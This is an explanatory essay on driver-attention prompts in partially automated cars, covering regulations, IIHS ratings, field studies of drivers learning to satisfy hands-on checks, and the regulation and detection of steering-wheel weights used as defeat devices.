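At 70 mph, a driver looking at a phone could travel 560 metres before a car approved under Regulation 171 had to begin stopping, and nearly 1,100 metres before a car had to begin slowing to satisfy IIHS. Under Regulation 79, a driver with no hands on the wheel could travel almost 1.9 kilometres before the lane centring had to switch off, wherever the driver was looking.

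The row for hands-free driving comes from the first series of amendments to Regulation 171, which the EU published in September 2025. Spain's official gazette, the BOE, carries the text. Manufacturers may now omit hands-on requests on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but the time a driver may look away falls from 5 seconds at 60 km/h to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. At 70 mph, the limit works out at just under 3.9 seconds, in which the car travels 121 metres.

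Several of the amendments deal with drivers who have learned how to satisfy the check. The design must prevent drivers from answering a hands-on request by just tapping the wheel. A quick glance at the road no longer gives the driver another full 5 seconds. If the driver looks back at the road after a request and then looks away again for one second within the next two seconds, the car must issue a new request immediately. It must also issue a request if the driver's gaze stays completely still for a long time during hands-free driving.

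The penalties changed too. The original regulation required the system to be disabled for the rest of the journey only when prolonged inattention had triggered the stopping procedure more than once. The amended version requires the system to stay off for at least 30 minutes of running time after a single stopping procedure, after at most two orders to take back control, or after at most three escalated requests in half an hour. Makers must also limit how many ordinary requests a driver can trigger in a given period. Without that limit, a driver who answered every first request on time could keep looking away indefinitely.

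Regulators have continued to relax the rules on keeping hands on the wheel while tightening those on watching the road. *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that UN member countries adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the proposal as covering manoeuvres that the car starts itself while it is withholding hands-on requests, and better monitoring of disengaged drivers. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objects that an eye tracker cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. The test-track results support this objection, since drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it.

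In January 2026, Norway worried that the new permissions would bring assistance too close to full automation. China, which was still developing its own national standard, asked for evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough before countries amended them again. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the drafting group chair's reply that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The timings in the table are therefore negotiated limits, and nobody at the meeting produced crash data to support them.

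Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-test programme, also assesses highway and interurban assistance under its *Assisted Driving* protocol (2026), which it revised in July 2026. UN approvals do not apply in the United States, and Mueller and colleagues described NHTSA's guidance on how such systems should communicate with drivers as almost a decade out of date. That leaves IIHS's ratings as the most detailed public benchmark for timing there.

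### How the cars scored

When IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, only one of 14 systems, Lexus Teammate, was acceptable overall. General Motors' Super Cruise and one of Nissan's two systems were marginal, and the other 11 were poor.

Half of the systems failed on the timing of reminders because they did not produce a two-mode alert within 15 seconds. These were the two from Genesis, those from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, Tesla's Autopilot, and the simpler of the two Lexus systems. Autopilot's silent stage alone could last the full 15 seconds. Tesla's more capable system, then called Full Self-Driving (Beta), earned an acceptable score. Nissan's hands-on system missed a good score by about a second. It gave visible and audible alerts after six seconds but did not add a third mode, a pulse of the brakes, until about 21 seconds.

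Both Genesis systems and the simpler Lexus system took no emergency action, however long the driver ignored the alerts. Only Super Cruise met all three emergency requirements, which are to slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the system until the car restarts.

Super Cruise and both Ford systems earned top marks for their reminders. But the Ford systems were still poor overall, partly because of how they handled seat belts and other safety features, and Super Cruise scored poorly for driver monitoring. Poor monitoring limits how well even a good prompt schedule can work, because monitoring provides the signal that starts the prompts.

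IIHS expected rapid improvement, since software updates could fix some of the faults. But in January 2026 the IIHS ratings page still listed the same 14 systems, and its Tesla entries referred to software from before the December 2023 recall. The scores record how common slow reminders were in early 2024, but they are a poor guide to how a current Tesla behaves.

### The price of a needless prompt

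Earlier and more frequent prompts also reach drivers who have done nothing wrong. In the Model 3s, 52% of the silent prompts appeared when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. At a steady 70 mph, the drivers' average rate works out at 22 prompts an hour, so about 11 of those would be unnecessary as checks on hands. Some of those drivers may have been daydreaming, in which case the prompt was useful by chance.

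A false prompt can lead to a lockout even when the driver is holding the wheel. Mueller and colleagues could see the driver's hands at the start of nine lockouts, and in eight of them a hand was on the wheel. These drivers then let several warnings pass, so the sensor was not the only cause. They may have assumed that the message was a mistake because they were already touching the wheel. But one person accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts, so the pattern may reflect that driver more than the design.

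A common complaint is that needless prompts are worse than useless because they drive people to switch the system off or cheat. Some owners do buy steering-wheel weights to defeat the prompts, but it is harder to establish how many others stop using the feature. In a survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, many regular users called attention reminders only mildly annoying and found lockouts far more unpleasant. That weakens the complaint, but the survey leaves out people who gave up on the feature. Switching the system off is a bad outcome if the driver keeps using a phone in a car that no longer steers itself, but not necessarily if the driver then pays attention to driving.

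It is better to respond to the complaint by making prompts more selective than by making them rare. Regulation 171 already does this in a small way by allowing 5 extra seconds when a camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. Mueller and colleagues suggest also adjusting the schedule during a trip, according to how often prompts have appeared, how far they escalated, and what the driver did after answering. A driver who puts both hands back on the wheel would get fewer prompts, while one who picks the phone up again would get the next warning sooner and louder.

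Such a system would be harder to test. IIHS's testers get out, lock the car, unlock it and restart it before each run of the reminder test, so a car that became stricter with a repeat offender during a trip would get no credit for it.

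## Testing how drivers change once they know the prompt

IIHS's ratings record how a car responds to a single lapse staged by a test driver. An owner who uses Autopilot regularly may answer more than 3,000 prompts a year, and the thousandth may affect the driver differently from the first. To measure any change, researchers have lent cars to drivers new to these systems and filmed them for weeks.

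### Fourteen newcomers and a month of Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Model 3 as a personal car for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras recorded the driver's face and hands, the touchscreen and the road ahead. Annotators reviewed the video frame by frame from ten seconds before each prompt appeared to ten seconds after it ended, noting where the driver was looking, how many hands were on the wheel and what else the driver was doing.

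In 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 prompts. They answered 98% during the silent first stage, and the other 72 prompts escalated at least to a tone.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage prompts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated prompts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage prompt | 3.45 s | 3.00 s | 3.00 s | 3.08 s |
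| Lockouts (number) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Between week 1 and week 4, the rate of first-stage prompts rose by 26% and the rate of escalated prompts fell by 64%. Both changes are statistically significant, but the estimate of the fall is much less precise because it is based on 38 escalations in week 1 and 9 in week 4. The true fall could be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

The video suggests that these drivers became less attentive, although a carmaker that counted only escalations would conclude the opposite. Around first-stage prompts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. Time spent looking away from both the road and the touchscreen rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on phones, food, conversation and other activities unrelated to driving. Drivers who let go of the wheel after answering a prompt did so about a second sooner in week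 4 than in week 1.

These figures cover only the moments around prompts, so an hour of driving with a firm grip and no prompts adds nothing to them. The number of prompts also varied widely between drivers, with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 381, so a few people supplied much of the data.

### Hands moved, eyes did not

On average, 52% of first-stage prompts reached drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, but that share fell from 80% in week 1 to 43% in week 4. Rough estimates from these shares and the weekly prompt rates show that prompts to drivers already holding the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while prompts to drivers with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. The torque check therefore made fewer mistakes as the month went on, but only because more drivers had let go of the wheel.

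The needless prompts may have contributed to this. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel and still has to nudge it every few minutes learns that holding it does not prevent the prompts. Mueller and colleagues did not test that explanation, and growing trust in Autopilot would produce the same pattern.

The prompts got some drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. Drivers had no hands on it for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-stage prompt, 40% of the time while it was showing and 35% of the ten seconds afterwards. On average, they watched the road slightly less after the prompt than before it, with the share of time spent looking at the road dropping from 77% to 56% during the prompt and then recovering to 74%. Activities unrelated to driving took up 26% of the time before the prompt and 23% after it.

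Many of the prompts reached drivers who were already watching the road, so a large improvement in the average was unlikely. Sunglasses and darkness also left about a third of the first-stage prompts without usable gaze data. Even so, the data show no increase at all, and some should be visible if the hands-on prompt sent drivers' attention back to the road.

### Whether lockouts deter

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, another had two, and two others had one each. The weekly number of lockouts fell from nine to one, and the driver with 12 responded more quickly during later lockouts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout deter excessive misuse, at the time and over the longer term.

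The decline is what we would expect if lockouts deter drivers, but the study had no comparison group whose cars sounded the same tones without a lockout at the end. The tones alone may have taught drivers to respond sooner, and ten of the 14 never experienced a lockout. A driver who loses the feature 12 times in a month is learning slowly from the penalty, if at all. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a sequence of increasingly unpleasant warnings teaches people to stop it early.

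Drivers can stop the prompts without becoming more attentive. In a model of which prompts escalated, each additional week in the study lowered the odds of escalation by 36%, while each additional 10 percentage points of time spent on activities unrelated to driving raised them by 9%. Distracted drivers were thus slower to silence the prompts, but experience had a larger effect. The model includes only 30 escalations because the rest lacked usable video.

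### Habituation, learned timing or distrust

A recurring prompt could become less effective in three ways, and each calls for a different fix. If drivers habituate to the prompt, a designer might change the sound or make prompts rarer. If they learn its timing, the designer has to shorten the gaps between prompts or monitor continuously. If they distrust it because it has so often been wrong, they ignore it when they believe they are complying, and the designer needs a better sensor.

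The month of Autopilot data allows a partial test, because the three processes should leave different traces.

| Change over the month | Habituation | Learned timing | Distrust | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | Longer | Same or shorter | Longer | 2.77 s, then 2.81 s |
| Escalated prompts | More | Fewer | More | 64% fewer |
| First-stage prompts | No clear change | More | No clear change | 26% more |
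| Time before letting go again | No clear change | Shorter | No clear change | About 1.1 s shorter |

Habituation explains these results poorly. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put a hand back in week 4 as in week 1, and they let fewer prompts escalate. Ignoring an Autopilot prompt brings a penalty, which kept drivers responding, but the response was only a nudge of the wheel. A month is also short, and habituation could still appear in people who have answered prompts for years.

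There is little evidence that prompts escalated because drivers distrusted them. Of the escalated prompts with usable video, 67% began with a hand on the wheel, compared with 52% of those that ended in the first stage. Perhaps drivers who were holding the wheel dismissed the message as an error. But more than half of all escalations happened in week 1, when 80% of prompts began with a hand on the wheel. If escalations had followed the weekly shares, about 63% would have begun that way. With only 46 usable cases, the difference between 63% and 67% is too small to mean anything.

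That leaves learned timing, the explanation Mueller and colleagues favour. They took the idea of an internal timer from *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (Atwood, Guo and Blanco, 2019). They predicted that drivers with such a timer would disengage more often but for shorter periods, producing more first-stage prompts and fewer escalations, and both changes occurred.

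However, the results fit only part of that account. The number of prompts rose, but it would have fallen if drivers had anticipated each prompt and nudged the wheel just before the icon appeared. Drivers also did not use up the silent stage, which can last 15 seconds. They typically put a hand back on the wheel within three. They had learned that a quick nudge after the icon appears is enough to prevent anything worse, so they did not need to count the seconds.

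Unpredictable prompts would therefore do little about such drivers unless the designer also shortened the silent stage or asked for something harder than a nudge.

### Volvo drivers and the hands-on rule

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, looked at distraction in general instead of responses to prompts. The researchers analysed video of 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, also used a torque sensor and prompted drivers to steer when it detected no hands for an extended period. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first, which kept lane centring active more continuously, and group C after the second, which gave the hands-on prompt a clearer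 icon and escalating sounds.

The table shows the share of highway time that drivers spent on distractions that required their eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. In each cell, the first figure covers weeks 1 and 2, and the second covers weeks 3 and 4.

| Group | Hours on Pilot Assist | Distracted, Pilot Assist | Distracted, driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
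| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted on Pilot Assist than in manual driving at first, but more distracted by the end of the month. Group C was distracted for almost a third of the time from the start. The large rise in groups A and B is based on little driving time. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, or roughly nine minutes of distraction, so a single long distraction could change it considerably.

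The coders saw at least one hand on the wheel during practically all of Group B's driving with Pilot Assist. In the second fortnight, almost all of the group's distraction was eating, grooming and the like, which even a perfect hands-on detector would have missed.

The stronger prompt may have shortened the time group C's drivers kept their hands off the wheel. With Pilot Assist on, their hands-off periods lasted about four seconds, while group A's averaged 11 seconds in the second fortnight. Volvo's representatives told the researchers that the updates should shorten these periods. Group C was also the most distracted, so a better hands-on prompt can apparently get hands back on the wheel sooner without reducing distraction. The comparison is weak, though, because the researchers also recruited and trained group C differently. Its members drove more on highways, and their training emphasised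 the benefits of the automation, while the first two groups heard more about its limits.

Group A consists of the same ten drivers as IIHS's earlier four-week study, which found a 17-fold rise over the month in taking both hands off the wheel. *Rinse and repeat*, the newer analysis, gives a matching figure of 17.4, but this compares the odds on Pilot Assist with those in manual driving during the second fortnight. Compared with the same drivers' first fortnight on Pilot Assist, the odds rose 9.6-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 figure runs from 3.4 to 88, so the odds were clearly higher on Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but how much higher is uncertain. Hands-off driving rose from 0.5% of the time on Pilot Assist to 6.2%.

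### A control day without automation

People who borrow a car get used to the car and the cameras as well as the automation. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate familiarity with Autopilot from familiarity with the Model 3. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) found a way to do so in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They lent cars from Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and Cadillac to 30 newcomers for six to eight weeks of commuting near Salt Lake City, and required them to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day each week. Coders compared that day with another from the same week in similar weather.

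Warnings became more frequent over the weeks, as in the Tesla study. Some drivers rarely received one, while others received up to about two a minute and treated them as a nuisance, silencing them with gentle pressure on the wheel or a glance at the road. The increase has therefore appeared in two samples and across several makes of car, although 14 of the 30 drivers in this second sample had Teslas.

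The results for distraction fit less well with the idea that automation causes it. Phone use and texting rose over the weeks, but they also rose on days without automation. Compared with those control days, drivers using automation listened to the radio more but did not text significantly more. They did text more than on stretches where they had chosen to drive manually, but they tended to choose manual control in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they were probably less inclined to pick up a phone. Ordinary field studies compare automated driving with whatever manual driving occurs, so researchers can mistake the effect of that choice for an effect of automation.

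Some of the rise may also have come from drivers getting used to the cameras. Texting was unusually rare in the first week and roughly stable afterwards, perhaps because drivers were on their best behaviour at first. The same could have happened in the Tesla and Volvo studies. This would not explain why Mueller's drivers let fewer prompts escalate, but it could explain part of the increase in their side activities.

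### The case that drivers stay vigilant

Fridman and colleagues (2019) at MIT reached a much more favourable conclusion about Autopilot. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time, and they found no failures. Fridman and colleagues call this functional vigilance, meaning that drivers notice what matters and know when to take over, wherever they look in between. Slashdot's *MIT Study*, which counts slightly fewer situations, reports that drivers acted before a problem developed in 90.6% of cases and reacted promptly in another 4.5%.

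This seriously challenges the studies of glances and hands. Looking away for two seconds on an empty highway may do no harm, and a driver who looks back whenever traffic thickens may be supervising well enough. Cooper and colleagues interpret their results this way because their drivers used automation less in demanding conditions.

The study's weakness is that the researchers found situations by starting from disengagements, which would leave out any hazard that the driver never noticed and Autopilot happened to get through. The dataset contained no crashes. Slashdot gives the total distance as 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, or about one tricky situation every 13 Autopilot miles. If the situations were independent, a record of no failures in 8,729 would still be compatible with one failure in about 2,900, or one every 37,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year on Autopilot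 would cover that distance in about three years.

In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist who admits to a poor opinion of Fridman's work, also objects to the study's sample. The project recruited Tesla owners partly through enthusiast forums, and these owners may have wanted Autopilot to look good. The drivers who borrowed cars had passed background checks and received more training than ordinary buyers get. Fridman and colleagues suggested that drivers may have stayed alert because Autopilot was imperfect and they had experienced its faults. If so, vigilance could decline as the software improves. Niedermeyer also quotes Elon Musk saying that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent.

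Later work from the same MIT project found that drivers looked off the road more while Autopilot was on. InsideEVs reports that researchers modelled glances before and after 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, and that driving-related glances were less frequent while it was on. Electrek described the result as a noticeable decrease in attention. This does not contradict the 2019 finding, since drivers could look away more and still look back in time when they took over.

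Most of this evidence comes from the long-running project introduced in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which supplied the video for both IIHS studies and for Fridman's. Agreement between those studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate projects would be, which makes the rise in warnings in Cooper's Utah sample more valuable.

### Newer evidence on takeovers

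Field data from 2026 cover many more drivers, but they concern what happens when people take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, then focused on the 6,206 clips in which the driver was keeping to the lane or following another vehicle.

In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have removed the difference in speed, so this doesn't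 necessarily mean that the drivers were late. But it is a reason not to assume that the car is safe as soon as the driver takes over. A driver who has just looked up from a phone also needs time to understand the situation before braking.

The clips came from cars equipped with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Openpilot sometimes controlled the car and sometimes only recorded the factory system. Many of the drivers had contributed their own recordings, so they were probably more interested in automation than most owners. As in Fridman's study, the clips do not include drivers who failed to intervene.

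### From changed behaviour to crashes

None of these studies shows whether drivers who know the prompt crash more or less often. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, and Mueller's drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot, too few to compare death rates. Reagan and colleagues say even the overall effect of partial automation on safety is unclear.

The change in behaviour could make driving safer or less safe. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, and long unanswered prompts became rarer. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them have little value. Drivers received more prompts but answered them faster, so the total time with an unanswered prompt on the screen barely changed. Multiplying the weekly rates of prompts by their average lengths gives about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 minutes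 in week 4.

The system's age limits what one can infer about Teslas on the road today. The Model 3s ran a dozen software versions from 2021 and 2022, all of which monitored the driver through the steering wheel and not the cabin camera. The participants were also new to the system, and Mueller and colleagues do not know whether their habits had settled by the fourth week. The measurements are specific to those versions of Autopilot, but people probably also learn the least effort that satisfies a prompt when they use other systems.

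An experiment can test readiness more directly than a field study by giving only some drivers a prompt and then making all of them take over. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng did this with spoken prompts that required a reply, as described in North Carolina State University's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025). In their first experiment, even prompts unrelated to driving improved takeovers, which Bai attributes to the prompts keeping drivers' workload at a suitable level. That supports the old vigilance finding that an interruption can revive attention if answering it takes some thought. But the prompts did not help the drivers who most need them. AlphaGalileo, a research news distributor, quotes Bai's warning that even driving-related prompts did not help people who were mentally absorbed in a demanding side task.

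## Dealing with wheel weights and other defeat devices

Drivers who are tired of answering the hands-on prompt can buy a steering wheel weight that prevents it. The weight applies a small, steady force to the wheel, which the torque sensor registers as a hand. It is a defeat device, meaning an object or software setting that satisfies a check without the attention the check is meant to ensure.

### The Autopilot Buddy

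The best-known wheel weight was the Autopilot Buddy, a $199 device that clipped magnetically to a Tesla's steering wheel. Its seller, Dolder, Falco and Reese Partners, had no connection with Tesla and advertised it as a "nag reduction device". According to Fleishman's *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs* (2018), the product's website was covered in disclaimers, including one that the device was for use only on a track. Car Throttle, in *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* (2018), could not think of a reason to use it there. The seller also told customers on the site to keep their hands on the wheel and admitted that the device restricted the car's safety features.

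The seller of Autopilot Buddy argued that Tesla had spoiled a good product. *Autopilot Buddy Reviewed By NHTSA, Gets Banned in U.S* (2018) quotes the seller's complaint that updates had cut the time between reminders from thirty minutes to less than one. The thirty-minute figure looks exaggerated, because Jake Fisher, head of car testing at the US organisation Consumer Reports, told Krisher (2023), in *Tesla ordered to disclose how many cars have been issued an Autopilot*, that the original interval was about three minutes. But Tesla had made the prompts much more frequent, and many owners resented it.

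On 19 June 2018, NHTSA sent the seller a cease-and-desist letter. It gave the company until 29 June to reply and certify that all US marketing, sales and distribution had ended. NHTSA's *Consumer Advisory* (2018), the agency's public account of the letter, gives only one legal ground, that NHTSA regulates aftermarket devices like this one as motor vehicle equipment. Heidi King, the agency's deputy administrator, also argued that the device stopped the car from warning drivers and so endangered them and other road users.

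### A letter and an order

The advisory's subtitle uses the word "order", but its text uses "letter". The difference matters because a cease-and-desist letter is only a demand. The agency uses it to object and to warn that it may take formal action, but the letter itself imposes no penalty, and the advisory mentions none.

If the seller had refused, NHTSA would have needed a stronger legal basis. The vehicle-safety chapter in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* (2022) offers two possibilities. NHTSA could have treated the weight as defective, since equipment can have a safety defect just as a vehicle can, as *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* explains, but it would have had to argue that a product was defective even though it worked exactly as its maker intended. The chapter also forbids businesses such as manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from making safety devices inoperative,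 but that rule doesn't apply to owners who attach a weight themselves. It also protects only equipment that a car needs to meet a federal safety standard, and no federal standard requires a hands-on prompt.

This uncertainty explains why news accounts contradict each other. *Autopilot Buddy Reviewed By NHTSA* reported that the agency had found the device illegal, while The Washington Post wrote in July 2023 that wheel weights "are not illegal". NHTSA had asserted its authority over one product, and the seller complied, so no court had to decide whether the agency had that authority.

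NHTSA used much stronger powers in 2023, when it investigated a setting in Tesla's own software. A hacker known as Green had discovered a hidden mode in which Autopilot ran without prompting the driver to apply torque to the wheel. Ordinary users could not access it, but Green switched it on in his own car and told The Washington Post that the nags were "completely gone". NHTSA learned that Tesla had introduced the setting into customers' cars, and worried that more drivers would try to activate it now that they knew it existed.

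On 26 July 2023, the agency's acting chief counsel sent Tesla a Special Order, a formal demand for information under the vehicle-safety law. The order (Donaldson, 2023) required Tesla to disclose how many cars contained the setting and how many had it switched on, how to activate it, why Tesla had put it in customers' cars, and what crashes or near misses had occurred with it on. A Tesla officer had to answer under oath by 25 August. An incomplete or late answer could cost Tesla $26,315 a day, up to about $131.6 million, and falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison. The order only compelled Tesla to answer questions, not to remove the setting.

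Fisher suggested to Krisher that Tesla might have relaxed the wheel prompts because it was using cabin cameras to watch drivers instead. If the cameras were a better check, the setting would not be a defeat device. However, when Consumer Reports had last tested Autopilot, in 2022, the cameras monitored drivers using Full Self-Driving but not those using Autopilot. NHTSA therefore had reason to ask what, if anything, replaced the prompts.

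### The market after 2018

The seller of the Autopilot Buddy stopped taking US orders on the day NHTSA announced its letter, but kept offering the device abroad. Later that year, the device returned to Amazon as a $229 magnetic phone mount. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘buddy’ hack to avoid ‘nag’ relaunches as ‘phone mount’* reported that the new listing did not mention Autopilot and warned customers not to use the product in a moving car.

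The company eventually blamed its closure on "inexpensive substitutes and China imitations" in a message on its website. If that is true, NHTSA's letter hurt one seller, competitors then drove it out of business, and the product became cheaper. Another accessory shop, Taptes, was selling a wheel weight of its own in 2021, according to Teslarati.

By July 2023, The Washington Post had found wheel weights for about $30 to $75 on Amazon and on Alibaba's AliExpress. Sellers described them as phone holders or safety hammers, and one promised to relieve shoulder pain. Two Amazon listings had each sold more than a hundred in a month, and listings on AliExpress had sold more than a thousand. Both marketplaces removed the products, which Amazon already prohibited, after the newspaper pointed them out. Meanwhile, the number of potential customers had grown because Tesla had expanded Full Self-Driving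 from about 12,000 cars to more than 400,000 in a year.

Police said drivers had used weights to trick Autopilot in two incidents around that time. In December 2022, a driver in Bavaria fell asleep with Autopilot on, and police followed the car at speeds of nearly 70 mph. In March 2023, a Tesla in North Carolina hit and severely injured a teenager who was getting off a school bus. These cases show that people use weights on public roads, but they don't show how often drivers who use them crash.

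### Why people buy them

Some buyers want to stop prompts they consider false. Their complaint is reasonable, since about half of the silent prompts in the Model 3 study appeared when drivers were already holding the wheel. Electrek advised against buying the Autopilot Buddy but accepted that some users kept watching the road. Those drivers may lose little by suppressing the prompt on an ordinary day, but the weight will also suppress it if they faint.

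Others want to read messages or sleep. They object even to correct prompts, so a more accurate torque sensor would not satisfy them.

A third motive is trust in the automation. A request to hold the wheel looks like a legal formality to a driver who believes the car drives itself. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that Elon Musk's claims about self-driving encouraged this belief. Chinese carmakers have faced the same criticism. Li (2025), in *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars*, describes executives boasting on social media that their cars can outperform experienced drivers. Carmakers acknowledge in their manuals that the systems cannot handle every situation, but leave this out of their product launches.

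Customer reviews cannot show how common each motive is. One Amazon reviewer was pleased to have driven 38 miles without a nag, which fits any of these motives. A driver's motive can also change. Someone who buys a weight to stop false prompts may start using a phone after a few uneventful weeks, much as drivers who borrowed Teslas and Volvos did more things unrelated to driving as they got used to the automation.

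### An empty seat and an unconscious driver

In April 2021, Consumer Reports (2021) showed that a weight could satisfy the torque check in its own 2020 Model Y with nobody in the driver's seat. The weight simulated a hand on the wheel, and the car drove on Autopilot up and down a closed half-mile test track without giving a warning. Fisher, who ran the test, concluded that the system "couldn't tell if there was a driver there at all."

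Trained testers carried out the demonstration at no more than 30 mph with safety crews present, so it does not show how many owners would attempt it. It also does not explain the fatal Texas crash that prompted it. A constable at the scene was almost certain that nobody had been in the driver's seat, but Musk said the data recovered so far showed that Autopilot had not been on. Kelly Funkhouser, who took part in the test, thought other makers' cars might be just as easy to abuse if they did not monitor the driver.

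The engineers suggested an inexpensive improvement in which Tesla would use the driver's seat weight sensor, already installed for the seat-belt warning and airbags, to keep Autopilot off when the seat was empty. That would have prevented the stunt on the test track, but a weight sensor can't distinguish a sleeping driver from an alert one.

A fatal train derailment had already shown that a person's weight is poor evidence of a working operator. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train derailed at speed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. The train's dead-man pedal did not apply the brakes. A special commission of inquiry found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, as Research Data Australia records, and that the static weight of his legs held the pedal in position after he collapsed.

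The operator, State Rail, had received warnings about this for years. WSWS (2004), a socialist news site that was harshly critical of State Rail, reports that management ignored doubts about the pedal dating back to 1988. In at least three reports between 1992 and 1996, consultants and experts warned that an unconscious driver's leg could override the pedal, and recommended adding a periodic check with a vigilance button. According to Rail Express, the inquiry also criticised the operator for relying on accident trends to identify risks. Accident trends are an especially poor way to find a weakness in a dead-man pedal, because the weakness stays hidden until a driver collapses.

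Nobody at Waterfall was trying to cheat, so banning defeat devices or penalizing their use would have made no difference. The pedal was flawed because constant force on it counted as a sign of life. A vigilance button and Germany's Sifa pedal, which must be released periodically, both require an action that a motionless body cannot perform.

### How software can suspect a weight

The same principle can help a car tell a weight from a hand. A driver's grip tightens, relaxes and shifts, and the driver reacts to bends and bumps. A weight exerts a constant force, and its torque changes only when the wheel moves. Software can calculate that change from the wheel's position and motion. If a fixed mass would account for nearly all the torque over a long stretch of road, a weight is a plausible explanation. The car can also ask the driver to respond when it already senses torque, then check whether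 the torque changes.

In 2022, Tesla owners began to report the message "Hands-on defeat device detected". The Washington Post noted that some said they had received it in error. Such errors are hard to avoid because a driver's hand can rest in one place for several minutes and produce a torque almost as steady as a weight's.

Even a low error rate can lead to many false accusations. Suppose one driver in 100 uses a weight, and in a month the software flags 90% of those drivers and 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 drivers, it flags 90 of the 100 with weights and 99 of the 9,900 without, so more than half of those flagged are innocent. If Tesla's 1.74 million FSD (Supervised) subscribers were still subject to such a test, about 17,000 of them would be falsely accused every month. If the software flagged only 0.1% of honest drivers, about 10% of those flagged would be innocent.

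The software would repeatedly flag by mistake drivers who habitually rest a hand in the same place, but never restless drivers. If every detection counted towards a suspension, a careful driver who keeps still could lose the feature for a week despite doing nothing wrong.

A suspicious torque pattern should therefore lead to another check before it leads to a penalty. The car can prompt the driver to move the wheel, or compare the torque with evidence from the seat or a camera. The prompt should be worded as a request to adjust one's grip, which takes an honest driver only a moment, because that driver would read a message about a defeat device as an accusation of cheating.

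### Comparing the remedies

A sales ban makes weights harder to find and deters established retailers. It works less well against sellers who can rename a weight and list it again, and it cannot cover every heavy object a driver might use. A clearer law would help somewhat, but it may not reach online marketplaces. The US Clean Air Act explicitly prohibits the sale of devices that defeat a vehicle's pollution controls, so regulators do not have to argue that such a device is defective equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced a federal lawsuit accusing eBay of selling these devices unlawfully, but a district judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that the law protecting online platforms shielded the company.

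Detection works whatever a seller calls the device, and a maker can add it to existing cars with a software update. But sellers respond to detection, and The Washington Post found one listing for a weight supposedly "adapted to the latest algorithm." The claim may have been empty, but it shows that the seller expected customers to worry about detection. A maker that relies on recognising particular devices has to keep updating its software. Requiring a response from the driver reduces that work.

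Punishing users avoids the problem of anonymous sellers, and China has gone furthest in this direction. In September 2025, a court in Zhejiang province convicted a man named Wang of dangerous driving. After drinking, he had switched on his car's assisted driving and fallen asleep in the passenger seat. He had installed a device that imitated a hand gripping the wheel, according to eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. The court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, or about $580.

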